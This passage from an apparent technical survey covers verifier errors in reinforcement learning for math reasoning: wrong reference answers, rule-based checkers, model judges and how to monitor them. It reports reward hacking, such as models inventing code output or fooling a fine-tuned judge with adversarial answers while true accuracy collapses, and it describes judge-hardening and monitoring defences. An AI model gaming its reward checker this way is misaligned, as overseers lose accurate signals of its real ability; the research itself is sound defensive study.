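Even so, the choice between simple checkers may rarely reverse an update. Xin recalculated the advantages in all 24,998 groups with four rule-based checkers. For any two checkers, at most 0.83% of groups contained a rollout whose advantage was positive under one and negative under the other. This comparison misses errors that all four checkers share, and a stronger model's answers may vary more in form.

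Random verifier errors can do less harm when they affect whole groups of rollouts than when they are scattered. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on Python problems and flipped 10% of the verdicts, either for single rollouts or for whole groups. Flipping a whole group exactly reverses every advantage in it, so the average advantage keeps its sign and is 0.9 − 0.1 = 80% of its true size. Scattered flips also change the group's mean and standard deviation, which distorts the advantages of the other rollouts. Qwen3-8B's best validation reward was 0.900 without noise, 0.891 with whole-group flips and 0.864 with scattered flips, though the scattered result averages only two runs.

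Real checking errors are more systematic than this noise. Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem came up, so the errors averaged out over training. A checker that cannot parse a certain reference answer fails on it every time. It typically rejects every answer in the group, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

A model can also learn to avoid or exploit a checker's errors when they follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two open models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a checker with specific faults built in. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common LaTeX format, the models stopped using that format and reached nearly their usual accuracy, though later than usual. When it rejected every response in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese.

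False acceptances did more lasting damage. In one experiment, the checker also accepted any response containing the word "python". The model began to write code and invent its output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The analysis by Rad and colleagues would rule out this collapse, because the checker accepted every correct answer, so TPR was 1 and J could not be negative. But J compares only the average rewards of correct and wrong rollouts, so it does not reflect that the reward favours a habit that makes the model's arithmetic worse. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model opened with it and still reasoned mostly correctly. Its accuracy levelled off below the usual level but did not collapse.

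The checker's overall error rate also did not reliably predict how much it harmed training. In another experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the correct one, and the model's accuracy levelled off. When the team changed the rule to accept close answers on only one side of the correct one, the checker initially made fewer mistakes but training went worse, probably because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate. The tolerances were 10% and 100% of the correct answer, far looser than the one part in 10,000 that some mathematics graders allow, so these results show how such errors can affect training but not how large the effect is in practice.

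Longer training did not reliably repair the damage. Using a perfect checker on every tenth step mostly prevented accuracy from levelling off early, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the model in most cases kept the habit that the faulty checker rewarded.

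## Training on wrong reference answers

If a reference answer is wrong, even a perfect checker will reward wrong answers every time the problem comes up. Few reference answers in MATH are wrong, but developers also train on larger collections that software helped to assemble. A language model extracted the answers for DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 competition problems, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025).

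Findings from 2026 differ on how many wrong references training can tolerate. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics with up to 70% of the references wrong. Zhu and Kang concluded in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that even 10% wrong references do measurable harm.

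### Active and inactive wrong answers

The harm from a wrong reference answer depends on whether the model ever gives that answer itself. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong reference active if the model can produce it and inactive if it cannot.

In the earlier problem of finding the integer n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°, the correct answer is 152, and the false rule that Qwen2-7B applied gives 28. Suppose three of eight rollouts answer 152, two answer 28, and three give other wrong answers. The table shows the GRPO advantages when the reference is the correct answer, 152; the model's own mistake, 28; or a typing error, 251, which no rollout matches because it is outside the allowed range.

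| Reference | Three rollouts with 152 | Two rollouts with 28 | Three other rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 (correct) | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| 28 (active) | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 251 (inactive) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the reference is 28, the update reinforces the false rule and makes the correct solutions less likely. If it is 251, all eight rewards are 0, so the rollouts are wasted but have no effect on the model apart from any KL penalty. *From Exploration to Exploitation* (2025) gives the same explanation for GRPO's moderate tolerance of wrong labels in models that process images.

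Yang and colleagues define an active answer as one with a probability above zero. Language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so nearly every answer meets this definition. In practice, how active an answer is depends on how often it turns up. An answer with a probability of 5% appears in about 34% of groups of eight samples, and one with a probability of 1% in about 8%. A wrong reference answer can therefore become less active as the model improves, or more active if training reinforces it.

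### Replacing references with the most frequent wrong answer

Rahman and colleagues tested active errors on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they took 2,048 problems from Skywork-OR1, a mathematics training set, and kept only those that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. They randomly chose a share of these, sampled 96 responses to each problem, and replaced each reference answer with the most frequent wrong answer.

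Each run lasted 496 updates, or about 15 passes through the data, with eight rollouts per problem. The tests were MATH-500, the AMC, two AIME exams, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math, a set of undergraduate problems. With up to 30% of the references wrong, most models scored close to what they reached when trained on correct references. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with 70% of the references wrong, while Llama models did worse once 50% were wrong. Qwen models also did worse on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data, once 50% of the references were wrong, so their tolerance for wrong references depends on the subject.

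Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast regardless of the share of wrong reference answers, so Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorizing answers. In ratings by a model judge, Llama's reasoning also supported its correct math answers less often than Qwen's did, though each measurement used only eight problems.

To test whether additional training beforehand could make Llama more tolerant of wrong references, the team continued pretraining the 3-billion-parameter base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They also trained it on 43,500 worked examples, either with or without the reasoning written out, and then ran reinforcement learning with 70% of the references wrong. The model with both the extra pretraining and the written-out reasoning improved most. Without the extra pretraining, neither kind of example led to a meaningful improvement.

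Rahman and colleagues emphasize the written-out reasoning, which mattered most in their other experiments. But the extra pretraining seems to be the main requirement for improving with wrong references, since the model that had it improved modestly even when the examples had no reasoning.

Some of the "wrong" references in these experiments may have been correct answers in unexpected notation, because an answer counted as wrong if Math-Verify did not match it to the original reference.

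### References verified to be wrong

Zhu and Kang found this problem in a dataset that Shao and colleagues had built for an earlier study. Its references were supposedly wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to DeepScaleR problems. Shao and colleagues had trained on them and scored within 5 points of clean training on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of these references and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the original reference listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent answer.

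Zhu and Kang removed the correct answers in four steps:

1. GPT-5 Pro listed all the valid answers to each problem.
2. Math-Verify compared the supposedly wrong reference with this list.
3. GPT-5 judged the references that still appeared to be wrong.
4. The researchers checked 100 of the judge's decisions by hand, added the errors they found to its instructions, and ran it again. They found no errors in a final sample of 100.

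This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. The gap between 16.4% and the original 8 in 20 is larger than chance would usually produce, so a few correct answers may have remained. If so, the experiment slightly understates the harm of wrong references.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for three passes, or about 600 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem. With every reference wrong, accuracy on MATH-500 was 9.0 points lower than after clean training and no better than with a reward for putting any answer in a box. Averaged over the tests, the drop in accuracy grew from 1.5 points with 10% of the references wrong to 9.8 points with 100%.

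With 50% wrong, Zhu and Kang also tried five variants of GRPO:

- Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation
- the forward correction, which they supplied with the true error rate
- DAPO, which leaves out groups with equal rewards and changes the limits on how far an update can move a probability
- TIS, which adds to DAPO a correction for differences between the sampling and training software
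- SAPO, which adapts the limits on each update

All five methods scored between 3.1 and 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained with clean references, and more than 3 points below it on MATH-500. None beat plain GRPO trained on the same noisy data by more than 2 points on every test. This is unsurprising, because these methods change how strongly the model follows a reward but not which answer earns it.

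The model matched the wrong references easily because they came from its own output. Its average training reward was 149% higher with them than with correct references. Test accuracy peaked at around step 200 and then fell. With several attempts at each problem, the trained model scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model.

When Zhu and Kang used random integers from 1 to 1,000 as references, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's, which seems to contradict the idea that inactive errors are harmless. The drop probably occurred because rollouts sometimes matched a random integer by chance. A single match among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of +3.87, and this dataset had no correct references to counteract it.

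Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of real human errors in training data, using a task in which models translate questions into database queries. They corrected 372 of 600 training examples and trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and corrected versions. The corrected data raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points. This is good evidence that wrong references also reduce the accuracy of larger models, though the original data had a very high error rate of 62%.

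### Correcting references during training

Updates on correctly labelled problems can also help with mislabelled ones. For example, a model that learns valid rules for cosines elsewhere becomes more likely to answer 152 even if the stored reference is 28. Yang and colleagues estimate that the correct answer gains ground on an active wrong reference as long as

γ(1 − ρ)G_c > ρG_n

Here ρ is the share of wrong references, and G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly labelled and mislabelled problems. The factor γ measures how much an update on one problem helps with another. If G_c = G_n, training tolerates up to 50% wrong references at γ = 1 but only 33% at γ = 0.5. The analysis assumes that the model initially prefers the correct answer to the wrong reference. The analysis may help explain Llama's results, since a model that memorizes individual answers would have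 a low γ.

Their method, online label refinement, uses the correct answers that emerge in this way:

1. Train on the original references for five passes. On each pass, record the most common answer among a problem's eight rollouts and the share of rollouts that gave it.
2. Fit a straight line to these shares. The slope must be above 0.05 per pass.
3. Check that the current majority answer is also the one that has most often been in the majority so far.
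4. If both conditions hold, use the majority answer as the reference. Otherwise, keep the original.

Suppose 152 is the majority answer on all five passes, appearing in 2, 3, 3, 4 and then 5 of the eight rollouts. Its share of the rollouts rises with a slope of 0.0875 per pass, so 152 replaces 28 as the reference answer. If training instead makes 28 the majority answer, the method cannot correct the error.

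Yang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-4B-Base with 800 training problems. For inactive errors, they used text that the model was unlikely to write. For active errors, they used wrong answers from the model's current rollouts. This is harsher than using a fixed wrong reference, because the reference is always an answer the model still produces. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, where the model scored 52.6% before this training.

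| Wrong references | Inactive, GRPO | Inactive, with refinement | Active, GRPO | Active, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.6% | 83.0% | 77.8% | 81.6% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 82.6% | 73.6% | 77.4% |
| 50% | 76.0% | 84.2% | 74.6% | 81.4% |
| 70% | 76.4% | 79.2% | 74.2% | 76.2% |
| 90% | 73.4% | 76.6% | 43.0% | 47.8% |

When 90% of the reference answers had inactive errors, only 80 problems were usable, but the model still gained about 21 points. With the same share of active errors, its accuracy fell below where it started. At error rates between 30% and 70%, accuracy differed by only about 2 points between the two kinds. Some of the variation is probably chance. For example, going from 10% to 30% inactive errors removes only 160 usable problems, which is unlikely to lower accuracy by 7.8 points when 80 problems are enough to reach 73.4%.

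Refinement added an average of 3.6 points with inactive errors and 3.9 with active ones across six mathematics tests and all five error rates. With 50% active errors, more than 90% of the majority answers it selected were correct. Its benefit was much smaller on a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base, where it raised MATH-500 accuracy from 85.0% to 86.6% with inactive errors and from 80.2% to 80.4% with active ones.

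Yang and colleagues also trained the 4B model without any references, rewarding agreement with the majority answer. It scored 76.4% on MATH-500, slightly more than GRPO achieved with half the references wrong. At that error rate, the original references helped only when combined with refinement.

*DE-Venus* (2026), a report on a training framework, reports gains from the same method on the same model. Its largest gains match those of Yang and colleagues to the decimal, so they are probably not independent confirmation. The framework also has a stricter version of the rule, which replaces a reference answer only if the new answer outperforms it by a set margin.

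### What explains the disagreement

The studies disagree partly because they compare their results with different baselines. Rahman and colleagues ask whether the model still improves, while Zhu and Kang ask how far it falls short of clean training. A model can improve and still fall short. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, training on eight correct examples raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's MATH-500 score by about 30 points, and a loss of 3 points would leave most of such a gain.

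The measured losses are also closer than the papers' conclusions suggest. In the experiment that flipped all the rewards for 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B lost 3.8 points on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang object that random flips do not represent a deterministic checker with a wrong reference. They are right that the errors differ in kind, but they measured a similar loss, just over 3 points, with 50% wrong references.

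Gupta and Joshi attribute the conflicting results to the kind of error, because random flips differ from wrong references that follow the model's own mistakes. This helps explain why Plesner and colleagues' model lost only about 2 points on Python problems when they randomly flipped 30% of the groups. It does not explain why Rahman and colleagues' results differ from Zhu and Kang's, since both teams used the model's own wrong answers.

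Training settings may account for some of that difference. Zhu and Kang used a learning rate five times as high and no KL penalty, so their model could move further from its starting point. Their noisy run peaked early, and a run with milder settings might have ended before the decline. Rahman and colleagues' models may also have benefited from unverified labels. If 16.4% of their "wrong" references were correct, a set described as 70% wrong would be about 59% wrong. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

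Wilson and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, examined how label errors combine across problems. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the labels preserved the direction of the update, but flipping the same proportion by a shared rule destroyed it. Errors in majority answers behaved like random flips. Training on correct references still produced a better final model, so independent errors can do harm even when each update points roughly the right way.

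The contrast between Qwen and Llama probably comes from differences in pretraining, as the experiment with extra mathematical text suggests. The measured harm also depends on the test. As active errors rose from 10% to 70% in experiments by Yang and colleagues, MATH-500 accuracy fell by 3.6 points, while the average on three tests outside mathematics fell by 10.1 points, from 56.8% to 46.7%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that the developers of Qwen2.5-Math acknowledge the model may have seen material close to MATH-500. A stable MATH-500 score is therefore weak evidence that wrong references did no harm.

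A capable model pretrained on mathematics can still improve when many reference answers are wrong, but no study shows that it improves as much as it would with correct ones. The 1.5-point loss at 10% is a reasonable rough estimate for active errors, although it comes from one model.

### Screening a training set

Trainers should first look for wrong references that the model is likely to match. They can sample 16 or more answers to each problem, preferably from both the model in training and a different, stronger one, and compare them with the reference.

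| Sampled answers | Possible explanations | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Most match the reference | the reference is probably correct | keep the problem |
| Most agree on a different answer | wrong reference, several valid answers, a checker error, or a shared mistake | check by hand first |
| Answers vary and some match | a hard problem, or an active wrong reference | keep it, but include it in a random audit |
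| None match and no answer dominates | a very hard problem, or an inactive wrong reference | set it aside, since it gives no reward |

Agreement helps find suspicious references, but it cannot prove which answer is correct. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared answer frequency with correctness on MATH-500, using 64 samples per problem from Qwen2.5-3B. Frequent answers were mostly correct and rare ones mostly wrong, while those in between could be either. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the majority answer was wrong on 25.9% of MATH-500 problems and 73.3% of AIME 2024 problems. Replacing every reference that disagrees with the majority would therefore introduce many errors on hard problems, which are often the most useful for training.

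Agreement among a model's answers says even less about whether they are correct once the model is rewarded for it. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded majority answers on science problems, Qwen2.5-3B eventually gave 0 as its final answer to unrelated questions. In one case, it correctly calculated a mass of 68.4 grams and then answered 0, which was rewarded because all the other rollouts also answered 0. Sampling the answers before training, while the model's weights are fixed, avoids this feedback.

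Trainers should also group the disagreements by source and answer format. If many answers from one source have lost their minus signs, for example, the cause is probably a single extraction fault. That fault is worth fixing even if it affects few problems, because systematic errors can do more damage than scattered ones.

Finally, estimating the overall error rate requires a random sample, because problems that look suspicious are not representative. If a reader finds 10 wrong references in a sample of 200, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 9%. The reader should solve each problem before looking at the reference and list all valid answers.

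## Adding a model to judge answers that the rules reject

Some developers combine rules with a model judge, because rules can't cover every notation and a model can often recognize that 45° and π/4 are the same angle. In this two-stage checker, the rules are applied first, and any answer they accept gets a reward of 1. If the rules reject an answer, the program sends it to the judge with the reference answer and often the question, and the judge's verdict becomes the reward.

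### Why the rules go first

Rules need very little computation, so running them first means the judge only has to check the answers they reject. The rules also accept easy correct answers that a small judge might wrongly reject. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested a judge with 1.5 billion parameters that accepted only 78.0% of the correct answers to MATH problems on its own. When Math-Verify ran first, the two together accepted 97.6%. Precision stayed at 99.2%, because most of the accepted answers had passed the rules, which almost never accept a wrong answer.

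However, this order does not shield the judge from wrong answers. The rules reject nearly all wrong answers, so nearly all of them reach the judge. Suppose the rules accept a share r of the correct answers and no wrong ones. Of the answers it receives, the judge accepts a share a of the correct ones and a share b of the wrong ones. Then

recall = r + (1 − r)a and false-positive rate = b.

Youden's index J is the difference between these two rates. With the rules alone, J is r, so adding the judge raises it only if (1 − r)a is greater than b.

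Not every judge passes this test. Gupta and Joshi cite a model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. The rule-based checker in the same experiment had a recall of 89.6%. If the judge had the same error rates on the answers that this checker rejected, adding it would raise recall to 98.3% but lower J from 0.90 to 0.65. To raise J, the judge would have to accept fewer than 8.7% of wrong answers.

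A judge that sees only rejected answers also cannot correct a false acceptance by the rules. If a problem asks for a factorization and SymPy accepts x² − 2x + 1 because it equals (x − 1)², the judge never receives the answer. The rules should therefore be strict and leave doubtful cases to the judge, which can read the question.

### TinyV

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how many of a checker's rejections were mistakes. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open reasoning model, answer each of more than 250,000 problems four times. Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker, rejected 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. The team counted a rejected response as correct only if two other language models both accepted it. By this count, 87,000 (38.5%) were correct.

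The 87,000 recovered responses are 38.5% of the rejected responses, but less than 9% of the million or more responses that the model wrote. The researchers read 200 of the recovered responses and found one mistake. That check would not reveal correct responses that either model had missed, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

In training, such errors can keep the model from learning from problems it is just beginning to solve, since GRPO gets no signal from a group with no accepted rollout. When the team trained Qwen2.5 models on 5,000 hard problems, Prime Verifier accepted no rollout for 50% of the prompts at an early stage, but only about 35% of the prompts had no correct rollout. By the end, Prime Verifier had rejected at least one correct rollout on 46.7% of the problems for Qwen2.5-7B and 50.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

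These rates are probably higher than in an ordinary training set because the team chose problems that models rarely solved, according to an automatic checker. A problem can score low because it is hard or because the checker can't read its answer.

Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that false rejections reduce how far each update moves the model, but their experiments are better evidence. The proof assumes that an update doesn't change the gap in success rate between a model trained with accurate rewards and one trained with faulty rewards. Since both runs start from the same model, there is no gap at first, and some update must create it.

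The judge, TinyV, is Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fine-tuned on 159,000 labelled examples, half of them correct answers. Some examples were real answers that Prime Verifier had rejected, and others were variations written by a larger model. TinyV takes the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and outputs only "True" or "False". The table compares training with and without TinyV.

| Model and reward | HardVerify-Math | MATH-500 | AMC | OlympiadBench | Average |
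|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Prime Verifier | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime Verifier | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |

Most of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that the team assembled because Prime Verifier misgrades their answers. Without that test, the average gain is 0.2 points for the general model and 1.6 for the mathematics model. On MATH-500, each model gains one point, or five problems. The training set also favoured TinyV, since the team chose problems where false rejections had occurred.

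The experiment may have understated TinyV's benefit because Prime Verifier graded all the tests except HardVerify-Math. A model trained on Prime Verifier's verdicts may have learned the notation it accepts, while a model trained with TinyV was under less pressure to learn it.

TinyV added 6% to the time per training step. Xu and colleagues also built a version that writes out an analysis before its verdict. Training with that version gave similar accuracy but took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues do not report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers, which is the b in the test above.

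### Rules and judges on 8,000 responses

Huang and colleagues, mainly at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, compared several rule-based checkers and judges on the same data. They took 1,000 problems from each of four training sets, collected 8,000 responses from Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, and had GPT-4o label each response. Two people then labelled 1,000 examples, some from a science dataset, and agreed closely with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

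All the rule-based checkers had a precision of about 99% or higher. Their recall on responses from the strongest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, varied more.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | Open-Reasoner-Zero | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% |

Huang and colleagues emphasize the recall of the verl checker, which averages 86% and falls as low as 78%. That checker mostly matches strings. Someone who already trains with Math-Verify has about half as many false rejections to recover.

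Recall was also lower for stronger models. Math-Verify's recall averaged 92% on the two DeepSeek reasoning models and was higher on the two weaker Qwen2.5 models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models solving harder problems, whose answers are more complicated to compare. Reasoning models may also write answers in a different style, and a comparison of four models is not enough to separate the two causes.

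For training, the team combined Math-Verify with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a general reasoning model with no special training as a judge. On the DeepScaleR responses, this judge recovered half of the correct answers that Math-Verify had rejected, raising recall from 93.5% to 96.8%. Its precision implies that it accepted between 1% and 2% of the wrong answers, so it narrowly passes the test for J.

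The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR with GRPO. At the best checkpoint of each run, the model averaged 57.3 points over six tests with the two-stage reward and 55.0 with Math-Verify alone. On MATH-500 it scored 82.4% compared with 80.0%, a difference of 12 problems. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, from 15.3% to 20.4%. AIME answers are whole numbers, so differences in notation are unlikely to explain it.

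Training took 25.7% longer with the judge, compared with 6% for TinyV, probably mainly because this judge writes out its reasoning before each verdict. The two teams also used different hardware and training settings. Training longer with Math-Verify alone did not close the gap in accuracy. Each score comes from a single training run, so some of the 2.3 points could be due to chance.

### Judges as graders in 2026

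Evaluators also use judges to grade tests, where the model under test cannot learn from the verdicts. *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Yosef, Anschel and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing symbolic comparison with a model judge. It shows cases where the rules of two popular frameworks, Lighteval and SimpleRL, fail on answers in unexpected forms, and reports clear improvements with the judge. A judge must also reject wrong answers, and a grader that accepts more answers may accept more wrong ones.

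Other evaluators keep the rules and add both model judges and human checks. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) tests models that can use mathematical software. SymPy checks each answer first. If it cannot establish that the answer is right, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash vote on it, and the researchers inspect 30% of these cases by hand. The human check is important because model judges tend to make the same mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

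MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics, used a procedure that could also catch wrong answers that the rules accepted. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a model judge checked answers alongside the SymPy-based parser, and the team reviewed every disagreement by hand. Fewer than 1% of answers needed review. If an answer had a formatting error, the program first prompted the model being tested to restate it. In August 2026 the team replaced the parser with one based on a model judge.

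The choice of judge can change which model ranks first. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, cleaned the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH and tested five leading models on 4,181 of them. They graded every answer with both Omni-Judge, the benchmark's original judge, and GPT-5 mini. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first with GPT-5 mini as judge but not with Omni-Judge. The judges also disagreed more on harder problems. The scores they gave one model differed by 3.3 points on the easiest quarter of the difficulty scale and by 12.0 points on the hardest.

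Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements about GPT-5's answers. They set aside those with faulty problems or references, and found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest. Some of its mistakes were on easy comparisons, such as a fraction in unsimplified form, but others were on comparisons that required real mathematics. In one problem, the reference answer is the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, and GPT-5 answered n(n + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. It takes a proof to show that the two are equal.

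Even a capable judge can misgrade an answer when the reference answer is wrong. Another problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference lists four pairs and omits others, such as (9, 2), for which 17 divides 85. GPT-5's answer covered all the solutions, but GPT-5 mini rejected it because it was instructed to treat the reference as correct. The mathematicians found 11 wrong or incomplete references among the 100 disagreements.

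Most MATH-500 answers are simpler than these, so a less capable judge may be good enough for them. The Omni-MATH results suggest that an evaluator should retest a judge before using it on harder problems.

### When a model learns to exploit the judge

In training, unlike in grading, GRPO reinforces any wrong answer that the judge accepts, so the model can learn to produce more answers of that kind. The rules do not prevent this, because they correctly reject the wrong answer but then pass it to the judge.

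Huang and colleagues saw this happen after they tried to improve their judge by fine-tuning it on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. The fine-tuning raised the judge's average recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73% on the answers in their fixed data that Math-Verify had rejected.

As a training reward, the fine-tuned judge did worse than the original. After about 450 updates, the average reward rose sharply, but the share of answers that GPT-4o considered correct did not rise and later fell steeply. The best checkpoint averaged 55.6 points, compared with 57.3 for the original judge and 55.0 for the rules alone. In training on Skywork-OR1, the average was 55.5 with the fine-tuned judge and 58.7 with the rules alone. On a general science dataset, training with the fine-tuned judge lowered the model's score slightly, from 36.4% to 35.9%.

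The fixed data did not reveal this weakness because ordinary responses rarely contain the kind of answer that the judge wrongly accepted. The team therefore built a separate test from 471 problems and 13 kinds of adversarial answer. Fine-tuning raised the judge's acceptance rate for one kind from 21.7% to 35.0%. One small mathematics model, used as a judge without special training, accepted up to 77.9%.

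Larger judges usually accepted fewer of the adversarial answers, but size did not reliably prevent errors. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of them on average, while Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a mathematics model of the same size, accepted 12.0%. The original 1.5-billion-parameter judge also had clear weaknesses in this test, yet the model in training did not exploit them. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model in training was too weak to find them, in which case a stronger model might exploit the same judge.

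Accuracy on fixed data is still useful for ruling out poor judges. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left the model worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Above that level, more accuracy may help little. The judge xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify at classifying answers, but using it as a reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

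### Direct verdicts and hardened judges

Judges that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning were more robust in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. The two versions of xVerify, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, accepted at most 1.1% of adversarial answers of the main kinds. When the team trained a model using the larger version to judge answers that Math-Verify rejected, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of the average based on GPT-4o's verdicts. The trained model's AIME 2024 score rose to 21.7% by the end of the run and did not collapse.

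Huang and colleagues give two possible reasons. An adversarial answer can steer the text that a reasoning judge writes before its verdict, and a direct judge writes no such text. Training on verdicts alone may also teach a judge to ignore features of an answer that are irrelevant to its correctness. The comparison doesn't isolate either reason, because xVerify also differed from the fine-tuned judge in size and training data. Not every reasoning judge failed. The model trained with one called general-verifier averaged 60.6 points on Skywork-OR1, 1.9 more than the model trained with the rules alone.

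Reasoning does make small judges more accurate on fixed data. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that it raised the accuracy of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters by about 10 percentage points on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. *Rethinking LLM Judges* found that free-form reasoning often made judges less consistent when marking whole worked solutions. Neither result shows how a judge behaves when a model trains against it. For comparing short answers in training, the evidence favours a judge trained to give a direct verdict, which is also faster.

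However, a direct verdict alone is not enough to keep training stable. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on MATH in which models were trained against a judge with a two-way verdict, and training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, typically within about 170 steps.

The researchers in that experiment then hardened the judge by fine-tuning it on adversarial inputs they had found. Averaged over ten runs, false acceptances during training fell from 655 to 42. Hardening also prevented all eight collapses that false acceptances had caused across two datasets. But when the researchers searched again, they found new inputs that the hardened judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

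Hardening therefore fixed the weaknesses that the models had been exploiting, but a longer run or a stronger model could still find others. In another study, a different hardening method cut the rate at which known adversarial inputs were accepted to 0.1%, but the researchers tested it only on fixed data. Gupta and Joshi count only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false acceptances during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Nobody has yet shown that a hardened judge stays reliable across many models and long runs.

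### How to monitor a judge during training

The model's answers change during training, so a measurement of the judge made beforehand can go out of date. The procedure below measures the judge on the answers it receives during training.

1. **Record which stage accepted each answer.** Save the judge's version, its instructions and its invalid replies as well. A sudden rise in the share of answers that only the judge accepts is an early warning.
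2. **Test the judge before training.** Use rejected answers from the model that will be trained, with labels from people, to estimate a and b. Do not use the judge if b exceeds (1 − r)a. Add a set of adversarial answers, and keep some of them out of any hardening data.
3. **Run an independent check at every checkpoint.** Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 training problems each time and compared the reward with GPT-4o's verdicts. The second judge should be stronger than the first and from a different model family, and its verdicts should never enter the reward.
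4. **Compare individual verdicts as well as averages.** False acceptances and false rejections can cancel out in the average reward.
5. **Have people read a sample.** Both judges may accept the same wrong answers. Most of the sample should come from answers that only the judge accepted, with some from answers that both stages rejected.
6. **Stop when false acceptances keep rising.** Go back to a checkpoint from before the rise, repair the judge, and repeat the tests with new adversarial answers.

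Suppose the rules accept 3,000 of 8,000 rollouts and the judge accepts 400 of the other 5,000. A reader checks 100 of those 400 and finds 25 wrong, which suggests about 100 false acceptances. The reader also checks 200 of the 4,600 answers that both stages rejected and finds 4 correct, which suggests about 92 false rejections. These errors nearly cancel, so the average reward is only about 0.1 percentage points too high, even though about a quarter of the judge's acceptances are wrong.

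At these rates, the judge still passes the test for J. It adds 8.8 percentage points to recall and accepts about 2.2% of wrong answers. If the next checkpoint's sample of 100 contains 60 wrong answers instead of 25, the model has probably begun to exploit the judge, and the trainer should stop the run even if the average reward is still rising.

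## Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

Answer matching gives sound and unsound solutions the same reward if they reach the right answer. The smallest change that takes the reasoning into account keeps the answer match as the reward and judges the steps only to choose which rollouts the model learns from. Larger changes lower the reward for flawed solutions, reward individual steps, or grade whole solutions. The largest change requires a formal proof that a computer can check. Apart from formal proof, these methods usually rely on a model to judge the reasoning, which is harder than judging whether two short answers are equal.

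### Step labels and answer labels in 2023

The OpenAI experiment that produced MATH-500 is the usual starting point for work on process rewards, but it did not involve training any model by reinforcement learning. Lightman and colleagues had one fixed model write all the solutions and compared reward models that chose among them.

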